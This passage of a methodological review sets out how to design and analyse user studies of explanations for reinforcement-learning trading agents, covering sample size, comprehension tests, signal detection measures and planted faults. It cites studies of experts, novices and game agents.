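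The professionals in *Knowing (Not) to Know* reacted differently to disagreement. Half of them saw plots of how each feature affected the AI's predictions in general. They then chose for each case whether to predict the outcome themselves or hand it to the AI, without seeing what the AI would predict. Among the real-estate agents, the explanations reduced overconfidence from 43 to 29 percentage points and raised the share of cases handed over from 41% to 54%. This made the predictions more accurate overall, but the AI would have done better still on its own. In the second experiment, in April 2025, finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The explanations lowered confidence mainly among those who felt the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

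That last result is less certain than the others. The researchers asked about the difference after showing the explanations, then compared the people who reported one with the whole control group. Those people may already have been less confident. A trading study could avoid this problem by asking analysts beforehand how they expect volatility, recent returns and trading costs to affect a position, then checking in each case whether the explanation contradicts those expectations.

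An explanation may also be readable only to people with the right training. In *Show Me How* (2025), informed users rated counterfactual explanations about 11% more understandable than novices did, while novices trusted the system about 3% more. But in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices tended to rate explanations more favourably than experts did, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Both comparisons use participants' ratings rather than tests of their understanding.

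Training in machine learning can cause its own errors. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without an AI background three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. All three followed the same recorded moves of one RL agent, but the first gave reasons in words, the second only announced its actions, and the third showed the numbers behind its actions. Both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers, and people with an AI background were more prone to it. The study measured perceptions, not decisions, but it is still a reason not to assume that a quantitative analyst will read an attribution chart more carefully than other analysts.

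### Professionals, students and borrowed knowledge

*Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison of financial experts with novices, though it involves persuasive text and no trading agent. The researchers recruited five experts with more than five years in the industry and eight students with a background in finance. Participants read a neutral summary of a company's earnings call and predicted whether its stock would rise or fall over three days. They predicted again after reading either a professional analyst's report or an analysis in which a late-2023 version of GPT-4 argued for a position the researchers had assigned.

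| Share of predictions changed | Students | All five experts | Three experts with over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After GPT-4's text | 31.3% | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| After the analyst's report | 25.0% | 28.3% | 21.2% |

The students found GPT-4's ordinary analyses more convincing than the professional reports (4.13 against 3.22 out of 5), while the experts found them less convincing (2.80 against 3.48). A study of students alone would therefore have ranked the two in the opposite order from the experts. GPT-4 still influenced the experts, who changed 14% to 17% of their predictions when it wrote as an analyst and 32% to 36% when it wrote as a promoter.

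Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that more experienced investors are less influenced by GPT-4, but this depends on the three experts with at least ten years' experience. If all five experts judged the same number of cases, the other two must have changed about 38% of their predictions after reading GPT-4's text, more than the students did. The researchers also selected 75 cases in which a forecasting model changed its prediction after reading the second text, so the rates are not typical of earnings calls in general. Accuracy fell from about 61% to 45% in both groups, but it is hard to know how far that would hold for other cases.

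Cipriani and colleagues had far more professionals, and compared them with 56 students in the same market. The students produced the usual bubble, and their prices differed from the true value by 39.2% on average, nearly twice as much as the traders' prices. Traders were also better at using private information, but not at abstract reasoning. 11 traders and 10 students solved a puzzle that required no guesses about other people. In the version played against others, traders came closer to the theoretical solution, apparently because they expected their peers to reason well. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that traders learn this on the job. Students could therefore be adequate for testing whether a chart is readable, but not whether an analyst senses that a proposed trade is odd.

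In *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen, at the University of Waterloo, instead gave non-experts some of the experts' knowledge. An online study with 100 participants added domain knowledge to explanations of credit decisions and found some improvement in how participants perceived the AI. In a second study, 60 participants made investments with an AI assistant. Some could read domain knowledge on a separate display, some received it through the assistant, and the rest had none. Participants with the knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong.

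Dikmen reports that they also performed better, but *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), a journal article that appears to describe the same experiment, reports no effect on overall investing performance. Both accounts report lower reliance, but the gain in performance is doubtful. Because the experimenter controlled who received the knowledge, the difference cannot come from age, confidence or choice of career, as it could between traders and students. However, reading facts on a screen is not equivalent to years of practice, so the study can't show how professionals would have behaved.

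### Separating expertise from format

Suppose experts who see a reward decomposition make the right decision in 80% of cases, and students who see attribution scores do so in 65%. This difference doesn't show that reward decomposition is the better explanation, because the study observes only the first and last columns of this invented table, and those are the same in all three rows.

| What is true | Experts, reward decomposition | Experts, attribution | Students, reward decomposition | Students, attribution |
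|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only format matters | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Only expertise matters | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Attribution is better for everyone | 80% | 90% | 55% | 65% |

Stratified assignment can fix this, but no statistical adjustment can, because nobody in the study has the missing combinations. The experimenter sorts the recruits into bands by their scores on the earlier tests, then randomly assigns half of each band to each format. Both formats then have a similar mix of people, and the experimenter can check whether the same format works better for both experts and novices.

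In a within-person design, every analyst uses both formats on different cases, so each is compared with themselves. Half the analysts start with each format, and the experimenter also swaps which cases go with which format so that neither format gets the easier cases. The main danger is carry-over. An analyst who has learned from a reward decomposition that the agent sells because of risk will remember this when later reading attribution scores, and the scores will seem more informative than they are. Reversing the order for half the analysts cancels this effect only if carry-over is equally strong in both directions, which is unlikely here.

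### What twelve analysts can show

Many decisions from a few people contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose twelve analysts make 40 decisions each, 480 in total. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between analysts. If $\rho$ is 0.2, then for a comparison between groups of analysts, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative is

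$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{12 \times 40}{1 + 39 \times 0.2} \approx 55$$

where $N$ is the number of analysts and $m$ the number of decisions each makes. Asking for 80 decisions each would raise this only to 57, and no number of decisions could raise it above $N/\rho = 60$. Doubling the number of analysts would raise it to 109.

A within-person comparison loses much less, because an analyst who is generally good is good with both formats, and this drops out of the difference between them. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single decision's score, the variance of the estimated difference between two formats is

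$$V_{\text{between}} = \frac{4\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{Nm}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{4\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{Nm}$$

With these numbers, the variance is 11 times larger when comparing separate groups than when comparing both formats within the same people. If analysts are right about 70% of the time, detecting a ten-point difference with 80% power takes about 146 analysts in two groups, or 14 who use both formats. Fourteen is enough if the better format helps everyone equally, but if its benefit varies between analysts with a standard deviation of ten points, the study needs about 21. All these figures are approximate, and slightly optimistic for small samples.

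Showing each analyst only one format avoids carry-over, but a study with thirty analysts split into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. That design is reasonable if the experimenter expects a large effect or very strong carry-over. Otherwise, a small study should probably use the within-person design and also report the results from each analyst's first format, where carry-over cannot occur.

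The analysis must account for who made each decision and which case it concerned. Cipriani and colleagues accounted for who made each decision by reducing each session of eight people to one number, because traders in the same market affect each other's prices. This left seven observations per group from 112 participants. The difference in mispricing had a p-value of 0.049 on a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would not have reached the usual 5% threshold.

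A mixed model keeps the individual decisions and estimates the differences between analysts and between cases along with the effect of the explanation. For the probability $p_{ij}$ that analyst $i$ decides case $j$ correctly, it could be

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F_{ij} + \beta_2 E_i + \beta_3 F_{ij}E_i + a_i + b_i F_{ij} + c_j$$

$F_{ij}$ is 1 if the analyst saw the new format and 0 otherwise, and $E_i$ is the analyst's score on the finance test minus the group's average. $\beta_1$ is then the effect of the format for an analyst with average expertise, and $\beta_3$ shows whether the effect grows or shrinks with expertise. The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ allow analysts to differ in how well they do and in how much the format helps them, and $c_j$ allows cases to differ in difficulty. The model treats these three terms as random draws and estimates how widely each varies.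 Without $c_j$, a few unusually easy cases could make a format look reliable when it would fail on a new set of cases.

The model cannot compensate for having too few participants. With six experts and six novices, the study could reliably detect a difference in how much a format helps each group only if that difference were at least 21 points. A study of that size would do better to recruit analysts with similar backgrounds and leave the comparison between experts and novices to a larger study.

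## Measuring comprehension

An analyst can make good decisions without understanding the agent. Someone who approves every trade is right whenever the agent is right, so a study has to measure comprehension separately, with questions that a person can get wrong. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which twelve people read two explanations of an agent's behaviour and answered the comprehensibility question "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, nine of the twelve gave an unqualified yes, but the question has no wrong answer, so a reader who misunderstood the explanation could also have said yes.

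Comprehension is easier to score than the quality of the trades. Nobody knows for certain whether selling Alder was right, but the experimenter can run the agent to find out what it does in any situation. An analyst who predicts that the agent will sell Alder when the data feed is broken has understood the agent, even if the sale is a bad decision.

### Questions about the agent

In forward simulation, a person predicts the agent's next action. For example, an analyst might see Tuesday morning's figures for Alder and predict whether the agent will buy, hold or sell. The experimenter has to hide the action and anything in the explanation that reveals it. A narrative that begins "The agent reduced Alder because" contains the answer, so analysts should read such narratives during practice and then make predictions for new cases.

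What the explanation describes also matters. In the human study in *ReShap* (2026), participants see states from Atari games and a readable version of the agent's policy, and work out which action the agent would take. This mainly tests whether people can follow the rules they are given. If those rules come from a surrogate tree, an analyst who applies them perfectly will still mispredict the agent wherever the tree and the agent choose different actions.

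A person can also predict correctly for the wrong reason, for instance by noticing that the agent usually sells whatever fell the day before. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* when they had GPT-4 predict the moves of an agent on a fixed north-south route. Given a sample of past moves, GPT-4 predicted the next one correctly about 60% of the time but never identified the reason for it.

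Counterfactual simulation tests the reasons more directly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it as a task in which a person sees the original input, the output and the explanation, then predicts what the model would do with a changed input. An analyst might be asked what the agent would have done if the fund had held only 6% of Alder that morning. Someone who thinks the agent predicts a fall in Alder will answer that it would still have sold, while someone who thinks 7% is a fixed target will answer that it would have bought one point. Only someone who takes trading costs into account will see that it might have done nothing.

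The experimenter should not ask about the same change that a counterfactual explanation describes, because the analyst could read the answer off the screen. The changed input should also fit the rest of the market data, since knowing what the agent would do in a market that never occurs may not help an analyst much.

An experimenter can also ask which three of ten inputs contributed most to the sale. Random guessing would get 0.9 of the three right on average. A fair answer key is hard to choose. If it consists of SHAP scores, analysts who saw SHAP scores only have to copy them, and analysts who saw another method's scores may lose marks even if they read them correctly. One way to avoid this problem is to include inputs that the agent never receives, such as company news, because the correct answer for those is not in dispute. Even an analyst who identifies every input correctly may not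 know how the inputs combine.

In *CausalXRL* (2026), eight experienced strategy-game players watched a recording of play and wrote down which factors affected which others. They compared their notes with a causal graph that software had learned from the same play. The graph only approximates the agent's behaviour, so a player who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong about the agent. The players also predicted what would happen a few steps later. All eight were right when they had a causal model of the current situation, and four of eight were right when they had SHAP scores and could look back at earlier moments. If each player answered one question with each display, four did better with the causal model and none did worse, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

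None of these questions is about the agent's general strategy. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, point out that RL agents learn to maximise reward over a whole episode, so testing people on an agent's next action can miss its longer-term goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. 100 lay participants looked at explanations of the agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals each agent was pursuing.

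Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action. The forecast helped mainly with the agent trained to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. A saliency map is a kind of feature attribution, so this gives some reason to doubt that attribution scores for single trades would reveal a trading agent's strategy.

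A trading study could train one agent to maximise return, a second with a heavy penalty for risk and a third with a heavy penalty for trading, then ask analysts which one had sold Alder. An analyst who answers correctly may still be unable to predict what that agent will do tomorrow. The agent also may not have learned to pursue the reward the developer chose. An agent trained with a risk penalty may have learned a habit that happened to reduce risk in the training data but will not do so in a different market.

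### Correcting for chance

Raw accuracy is misleading when an agent does the same thing most of the time. Suppose an agent holds in 70 of 100 test cases, buys in 20 and sells in 10. One analyst answers "hold" every time and scores 70%. Another analyst also scores 70%, with these invented answers:

| | Answered hold | Answered buy | Answered sell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent held | 50 | 12 | 8 | 70 |
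| Agent bought | 3 | 14 | 3 | 20 |
| Agent sold | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 28 | 17 | 100 |

This analyst correctly predicted 20 of the agent's 30 trades, while the one who always answered "hold" predicted none. Cohen's kappa captures the difference by subtracting the agreement that would be expected if each analyst had given the same mix of answers in random order:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

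Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the analyst who always answers "hold", both are 0.70, so kappa is 0. For the analyst in the table,

$$p_e = 0.70 \times 0.55 + 0.20 \times 0.28 + 0.10 \times 0.17 = 0.458$$

and kappa is $(0.70-0.458)/(1-0.458)$, or about 0.45. Perfect prediction would give a kappa of 1.

However, an analyst can get a higher kappa by predicting too many trades, as the analyst in the table partly does. Someone who scored 70% with exactly the agent's own mix of answers (70 "hold", 20 "buy" and 10 "sell") would have an expected agreement of 0.54 and a kappa of only about 0.35. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of answers along with kappa.

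If analysts predict portfolio weights instead of trades, their predictions need a different baseline. Most weights change little from one day to the next, so repeating yesterday's weight will usually give a close answer. If that rule misses by 0.8 percentage points on average and an analyst misses by 0.6, the analyst's average error is a quarter smaller.

Few analysts would answer 100 prediction questions. With 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.45 would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. A 20-question test can help compare groups, but it is too imprecise to establish whether a particular analyst understands the agent.

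### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers usually try to raise an explanation's fidelity on the assumption that people will then understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with forward simulation in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They wanted to control exactly how correct each explanation was, which is impossible with a real model, so they simulated one. They generated curves of 200 points, and each curve had either a peak or a valley hidden among random movements. The simulated AI labelled curves with a peak A and curves with a valley B.

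A heatmap, like those that feature-attribution methods produce, highlighted part of each curve. For one group of participants, the highlighting was centred on the whole peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch. The heatmap showed participants where to look but not which label to expect, so they still had to work out the rule.

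The 200 participants were lay people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true pattern | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Described the right pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

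Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and hardly changed between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were compatible with both no loss and a loss of nearly 15 points.

Participants' scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time, but many of the others scored close to chance. When the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The standard deviation of scores in the 55% group was 12.5 percentage points, close to the 11 or so that guessing would produce, so most of that group were probably guessing.

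Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used, and 126 of the 200 described a wrong one. Of the 23 participants who predicted accurately and whose highlighting was fully correct, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two named no pattern. Some of them may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, and short written answers are hard to classify. But an analyst who has to justify a trade to a risk committee must be able to describe the agent's reasons, and a test of prediction alone would have passed 11 people who did not describe the pattern correctly.

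The percentages can't be applied to other measures of fidelity. A surrogate tree that matches the agent on 85% of days is wrong on the other 15%, whereas the heatmaps with 85% overlap were slightly off on every curve. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just gave them no useful information. But it casts doubt on the assumption that every gain in fidelity improves understanding, and many people failed even with a perfect explanation.

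### Predicting moves from written explanations

Zhang and colleagues tested written explanations in a search-and-rescue game, in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. Their software fits a surrogate tree to an agent's behaviour, extracts the rules that apply in the current situation and passes them to a language model, which writes the explanation. A developer could produce explanations of a portfolio agent's behaviour in much the same way.

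The 29 participants, mostly university students, watched an agent move and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Besides the tree-based explanations, they saw some from a language model that had only a sample of the agent's past moves, some that listed the tree's rules in a fixed template, and some by a human expert.

Participants predicted significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the template or no explanation. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the paper's main text and appendix assign the same odds ratios to different comparisons. The odds ratio for the comparison with no explanation is 4.0 in the main text and 14.2 in the appendix.

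That comparison is also weak because participants always predicted first without an explanation, so they had a second look at the case before predicting again. A control group could have predicted twice without reading anything in between. The comparisons between kinds of explanation are sounder, because every explanation followed a first attempt. Even so, participants were told to predict the agent's next move "according to the explanation", so the scores partly reflect how well they read the text. The agents also appear to have followed hand-written strategies, such as clearing rubble as soon as they found it, rather than strategies learned through RL.

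### Ratings compared with tests

The same participants also compared explanations in pairs and rated which was more helpful. They showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the sample-based ones, although they predicted far better with the tree-based ones. In interviews, some acknowledged that a sample-based explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also could not tell which explanations contained made-up information.

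Ratings were not much better in the heatmap experiment. With fully correct highlighting, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy was close to chance, but 40% and 37% of participants still agreed. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and then only loosely (0.28 to 0.43). A firm can't rely on this correlation because it has no way of knowing whether its own agent's explanations are fully correct.

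In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood an explanation and how often they identified the goal. Confidence in individual answers rose with accuracy when people watched the videos, but people who read descriptions of the next action were less accurate the more confident they were.

Ratings and test scores sometimes agree. In the user study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about a team of agents more accurately with the new explanations than with the baseline, and also rated the new ones higher. The players in *CausalXRL* gave the causal models high ratings and predicted well with them. In both studies, the researchers needed the test scores to know that the high ratings were deserved. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether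 analysts would be willing to use a format.

### Prediction and the analyst's job

Analysts see the agent's proposal and decide whether to approve it. This is a different task from predicting what the agent will do, and someone could be good at one and bad at the other. An analyst might correctly predict that the agent will sell Alder whenever volatility jumps and still fail to notice that the volatility figure is wrong. Baer and colleagues accept that success in a prediction test does not necessarily carry over to joint performance with an AI, but they argue that prediction is a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to rely on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

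This reply is persuasive for some overrides but not all. An analyst must be able to predict what the agent would normally do to notice that a proposed sale is unusual for it, and forward simulation measures that ability. To override the sale because of a takeover rumour, the analyst only needs to know that the agent receives no news. A question about the agent's inputs would test this better than any number of predictions. Finding the cause of an agent's failure takes more than predicting its actions or knowing its inputs, because the analyst also has to recognise that something has gone wrong.

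Comprehension tests can also help explain a disappointing result. The fraud experiments measured decisions, time and confidence, so it is hard to tell whether the analysts misread the attributions or understood them but did not find them useful. A clearer chart might prevent misreading, but it would not make the attributions more useful.

A trading study should therefore measure both decisions and comprehension. It should measure decisions first, because practice at predicting the agent could make analysts study the explanations more closely than they would at work. A short comprehension test on new cases can follow. Every group should take it, since an experienced trader who has seen no explanations may still guess that an agent will sell a stock whose volatility has jumped. The most useful comparison is with the analysts who saw the agent's actions but no explanations, because they have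 had just as long to learn its behavior by watching it.

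## Measuring the detection of anomalies

An analyst who can predict what the agent will do may still approve its mistakes, such as the sale of Alder caused by the faulty data feed. An anomaly is a case where the agent, its data or the market departs from the conditions under which a firm should let the agent trade. To measure how well analysts detect anomalies, an experimenter has to plant some among normal trades, then count the anomalies analysts miss and the normal trades they wrongly flag.

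### Planting faults

Analysts may have to catch several kinds of fault and recognise losses that were not caused by a fault. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | How to create it | How to establish the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | Replace Alder's true volatility of 22% with 35% | Run the agent on the true figure and compare the value of the two trades |
| Unfamiliar market | Raise correlations between stocks to 0.9 when they never passed 0.5 in training | Simulate the new market many times and compare the agent with leaving the portfolio alone |
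| Spurious input | Let an irrelevant figure rise before good days in training, then break the link | Change only that figure and see whether the trade changes |
| Exploited reward | Leave trading costs out of the reward in training, then charge 0.1% | Recalculate the value of the trades with costs included |
| Bad luck | Choose sound trades that happened to lose money | Simulate the same decision many times and check that it was the better option on average |

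Unlucky losses belong among the normal trades. Without them, an analyst could score well by raising an alarm after every loss.

A real fault doesn't always make the trade wrong. If the feed shows a volatility of 23% instead of 22%, the agent will probably make the same trade, and an agent may trade well in a market it has never encountered. The experimenter must therefore decide in advance how to score alarms about harmless faults. One option is to count a fault only if it lowers the value of the trade by some minimum, such as one basis point, and to leave smaller faults out of the scoring.

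Excessive trading is hard to recognise from a single proposal. If an agent trades 20% of the fund every day at a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, the fund pays 0.02% of its value in costs each day, or about 5% a year, yet each day's trades may look reasonable. To detect excessive trading, analysts need to see the trading history and judge a run of trades as a whole.

Planted faults can easily be too obvious or too well hidden. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained agents to play the video game Space Invaders with part of the screen masked. An agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half, which people easily noticed. An agent that could not see the bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Masking the barriers had no effect because the agent learned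 where they were. The researchers settled on masking the agent's own ship. That agent scored about as well as a normal one, and people could not pick it out by watching it play.

Experimenters can also look for faults that arise on their own. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes searching for episodes in which an agent fails, then trying to learn readable rules that characterise them. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, wrote scripts to search an agent's predictions for violations of a strategy game's rules, such as a damaged base regaining health. Participants in trial runs rarely noticed some of these faults, so the researchers exaggerated them. This made the experiment workable but probably overstated how many faults people would find in practice.

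### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty trades that the analyst flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of normal trades that the analyst flags. An analyst can raise $H$ by flagging more trades, but this also raises $F$.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty trades from normal ones from the readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that every trade looks suspicious to some degree, and that the analyst raises an alarm when the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from trade to trade along a bell curve, with a higher average for faulty trades. In the simplest version, the two curves have the same width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, shows where the analyst has put the threshold:

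$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. An analyst with a positive $c$ is reluctant to raise alarms, while one with a negative $c$ raises them readily. An analyst who is guessing has a d′ of 0.

In this invented case, an analyst judges 20 faulty and 180 normal trades without explanations, then an equivalent set with them.

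| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| False alarms | 18 of 180 (10%) | 45 of 180 (25%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Response bias ($c$) | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 44% | 27% |

The analyst catches three more faults with the explanations, but discrimination does not improve. The explanations mainly make the analyst more willing to raise an alarm. With a d′ of 1.81, the same analyst could have caught about 17 faults without explanations by accepting 45 false alarms. Telling analysts to be more suspicious might therefore have worked as well.

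More alarms may still be worthwhile. Catching three more faults justifies 27 more false alarms if missing a fault costs more than nine times as much as investigating a false alarm. A broken feed that goes unnoticed for a week could easily cost that much.

The small difference in d′ means little with so few faulty trades. If the trades are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.0 to +0.8, so the explanations could have made discrimination much better or much worse. Almost 90% of the uncertainty comes from the faulty trades, so adding more normal ones would hardly narrow the interval.

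The formula also fails if an analyst catches every fault, because $z(1)$ is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each of the counts of faulty and normal trades. Asking analysts to rate their suspicion from 1 to 5 is better than asking for a yes or no, because the experimenter can see how hits and false alarms change together as the threshold moves, and check whether the two curves are equally wide.

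### Rare faults

One trade in ten is faulty in the worked case. If only one in a hundred were faulty and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 trades would contain ten faults. Without explanations, the analyst would catch seven of them and raise 99 false alarms, so about one alarm in 15 would be real. With explanations, about one in 30 would be real. Analysts who keep investigating false alarms will probably start to raise fewer alarms.

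Raising fewer alarms can even be rational. If $p$ is the share of trades that are faulty, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

Suppose an analyst with a d′ of 1.81 wants to be right as often as possible, so misses and false alarms count equally. The best threshold catches 82% of faults when half the trades are faulty, 38% when a tenth are, and only 5% when a hundredth are, even though the analyst is equally able in all three cases. If a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at a fault rate of 1% catches about half the faults. The way a study pays its participants can therefore greatly change how many faults they catch.

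Attention can also decline. In experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people have repeatedly missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A study in which half the trades are faulty could therefore badly overestimate the share of faults analysts would catch at work. But at a realistic rate of 1%, each analyst would see far too few faults to estimate d′. A rate of about 10% is a reasonable compromise if researchers report d′ and $c$ and do not present the hit rate as a prediction of the rate on the trading floor.

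### Finding faults in game agents

An analyst who suspects a fault also needs to know its cause, because a broken feed and a badly trained policy require different repairs. Khanna and colleagues distinguish a failure, which is a visibly poor decision, from the fault in the agent's reasoning that produced it. In most studies of fault-finding with RL agents, researchers tell participants from the start that something is wrong, then test whether they can identify the fault.

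Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee in a small, unchanging simulated world, then altered that world so that the agents failed or became inefficient. Seventy lay participants watched videos and snapshots of the agents and had to work out what had changed. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. The researchers produced these pictures with a world model, a network that learns how the environment changes, which they had also trained to run backwards. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

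| Correct cause identified | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

These differences are large, and each is statistically significant. The pictures helped least where an agent depended on an object that the recipe did not require. Only ten of the 37 people with pictures identified this anomaly, which is the closest equivalent to a trading agent with a spurious input. Participants may have looked for a cause that ought to matter, as an analyst might when reviewing a sale of Alder.

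The pictures allowed participants to compare the actual scene with the expected one. A trading display could similarly show that prices this calm normally go with a volatility of about 22%. That would help analysts detect corrupted data, but not an exploited reward, because the inputs would look the same as in training. Singh and colleagues included no runs in which the agent worked properly, so their study can't show whether the pictures would have caused false alarms.

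Olson and colleagues tested whether people could notice a faulty agent and diagnose its fault. They told 60 people who were not machine-learning experts that one of two Space Invaders agents had malfunctioning sensors. Participants watched each agent play one game, said which they thought was faulty, and chose which of four objects it could not see. They then studied ten screenshots with explanations from each agent and answered again. For half the participants, the explanation was a counterfactual state, a generated image with a small change that would have made the agent act differently. The other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently.

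| | Picked the faulty agent, before and after | Named the flaw, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% → 90% | 0% → 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% → 47% | 0% → 17% |

The generated images helped because they never moved the ship when explaining the agent that could not see it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a newer method for generating such images also left that ship in place, so the clue does not depend on one image generator. The real frames were perfectly faithful to the game, but some differed from the original in many ways, including the ship's position. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance (p = 0.14), although both kinds of explanation are wrongly described as significant improvements in one passage of the paper. The people who saw real frames also had a second chance to answer and did not improve, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gain with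 generated images. Even with generated images, a third of the people who picked the right agent could not say what was wrong with it.

A trading system could have a similar flaw. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues trained a portfolio agent that had no information about its own holdings. An analyst who saw twenty counterfactuals for such an agent, none of which changed the holdings, might work out that the agent lacked this information. However, Olson and colleagues' participants knew that exactly one of two agents was faulty, whereas an analyst usually has one agent and no copy without the flaw to compare it with.

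How people search for faults can matter as much as the explanation they are given. Khanna and colleagues tested After-Action Review for AI, a procedure they adapted from US Army debriefings. Their 65 participants, who had played strategy games but had no training in AI, looked for ten faults in an RL agent's predictions. Everyone saw the same diagram of the moves the agent had evaluated, the states it predicted would follow and its estimated chances of winning. The group using the review also answered set questions about what the agent had done, why, and what should change, and had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another.

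The review group found 23% of the faults, compared with 8% for the other group. They submitted about twice as many reports (13.2 against 6.3 on average), but a larger share of their reports also matched a fault (18% against 12%, p = 0.046), which suggests that they were not merely readier to complain. Every diagram contained the faults, so there were no normal cases from which to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. In earlier experiments with the same procedure, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that participants could use this kind of agent's explanations to show that its predictions were false. Set questions could suit a weekly review of a trading agent, but the participants had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, far more than an analyst has when a trade is waiting.

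Some agents are faulty only in certain conditions. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, built a driving agent that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. They had 160 participants watch five recorded episodes, then look at pairs of paused scenes and choose the one in which they would take over. People did better when the episodes gave a fuller picture of the agent's policy (p = 0.02), although only five questions counted toward the score. Because participants had to choose one scene from each pair, a general readiness to raise alarms could not affect their scores, but an analyst is never told in advance that one of two trades is faulty. In a pilot study, participants who had seen a collision tended to associate the agent with collisions regardless of how it otherwise drove. One dramatic loss in a summary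 of a trading agent could similarly distract analysts.

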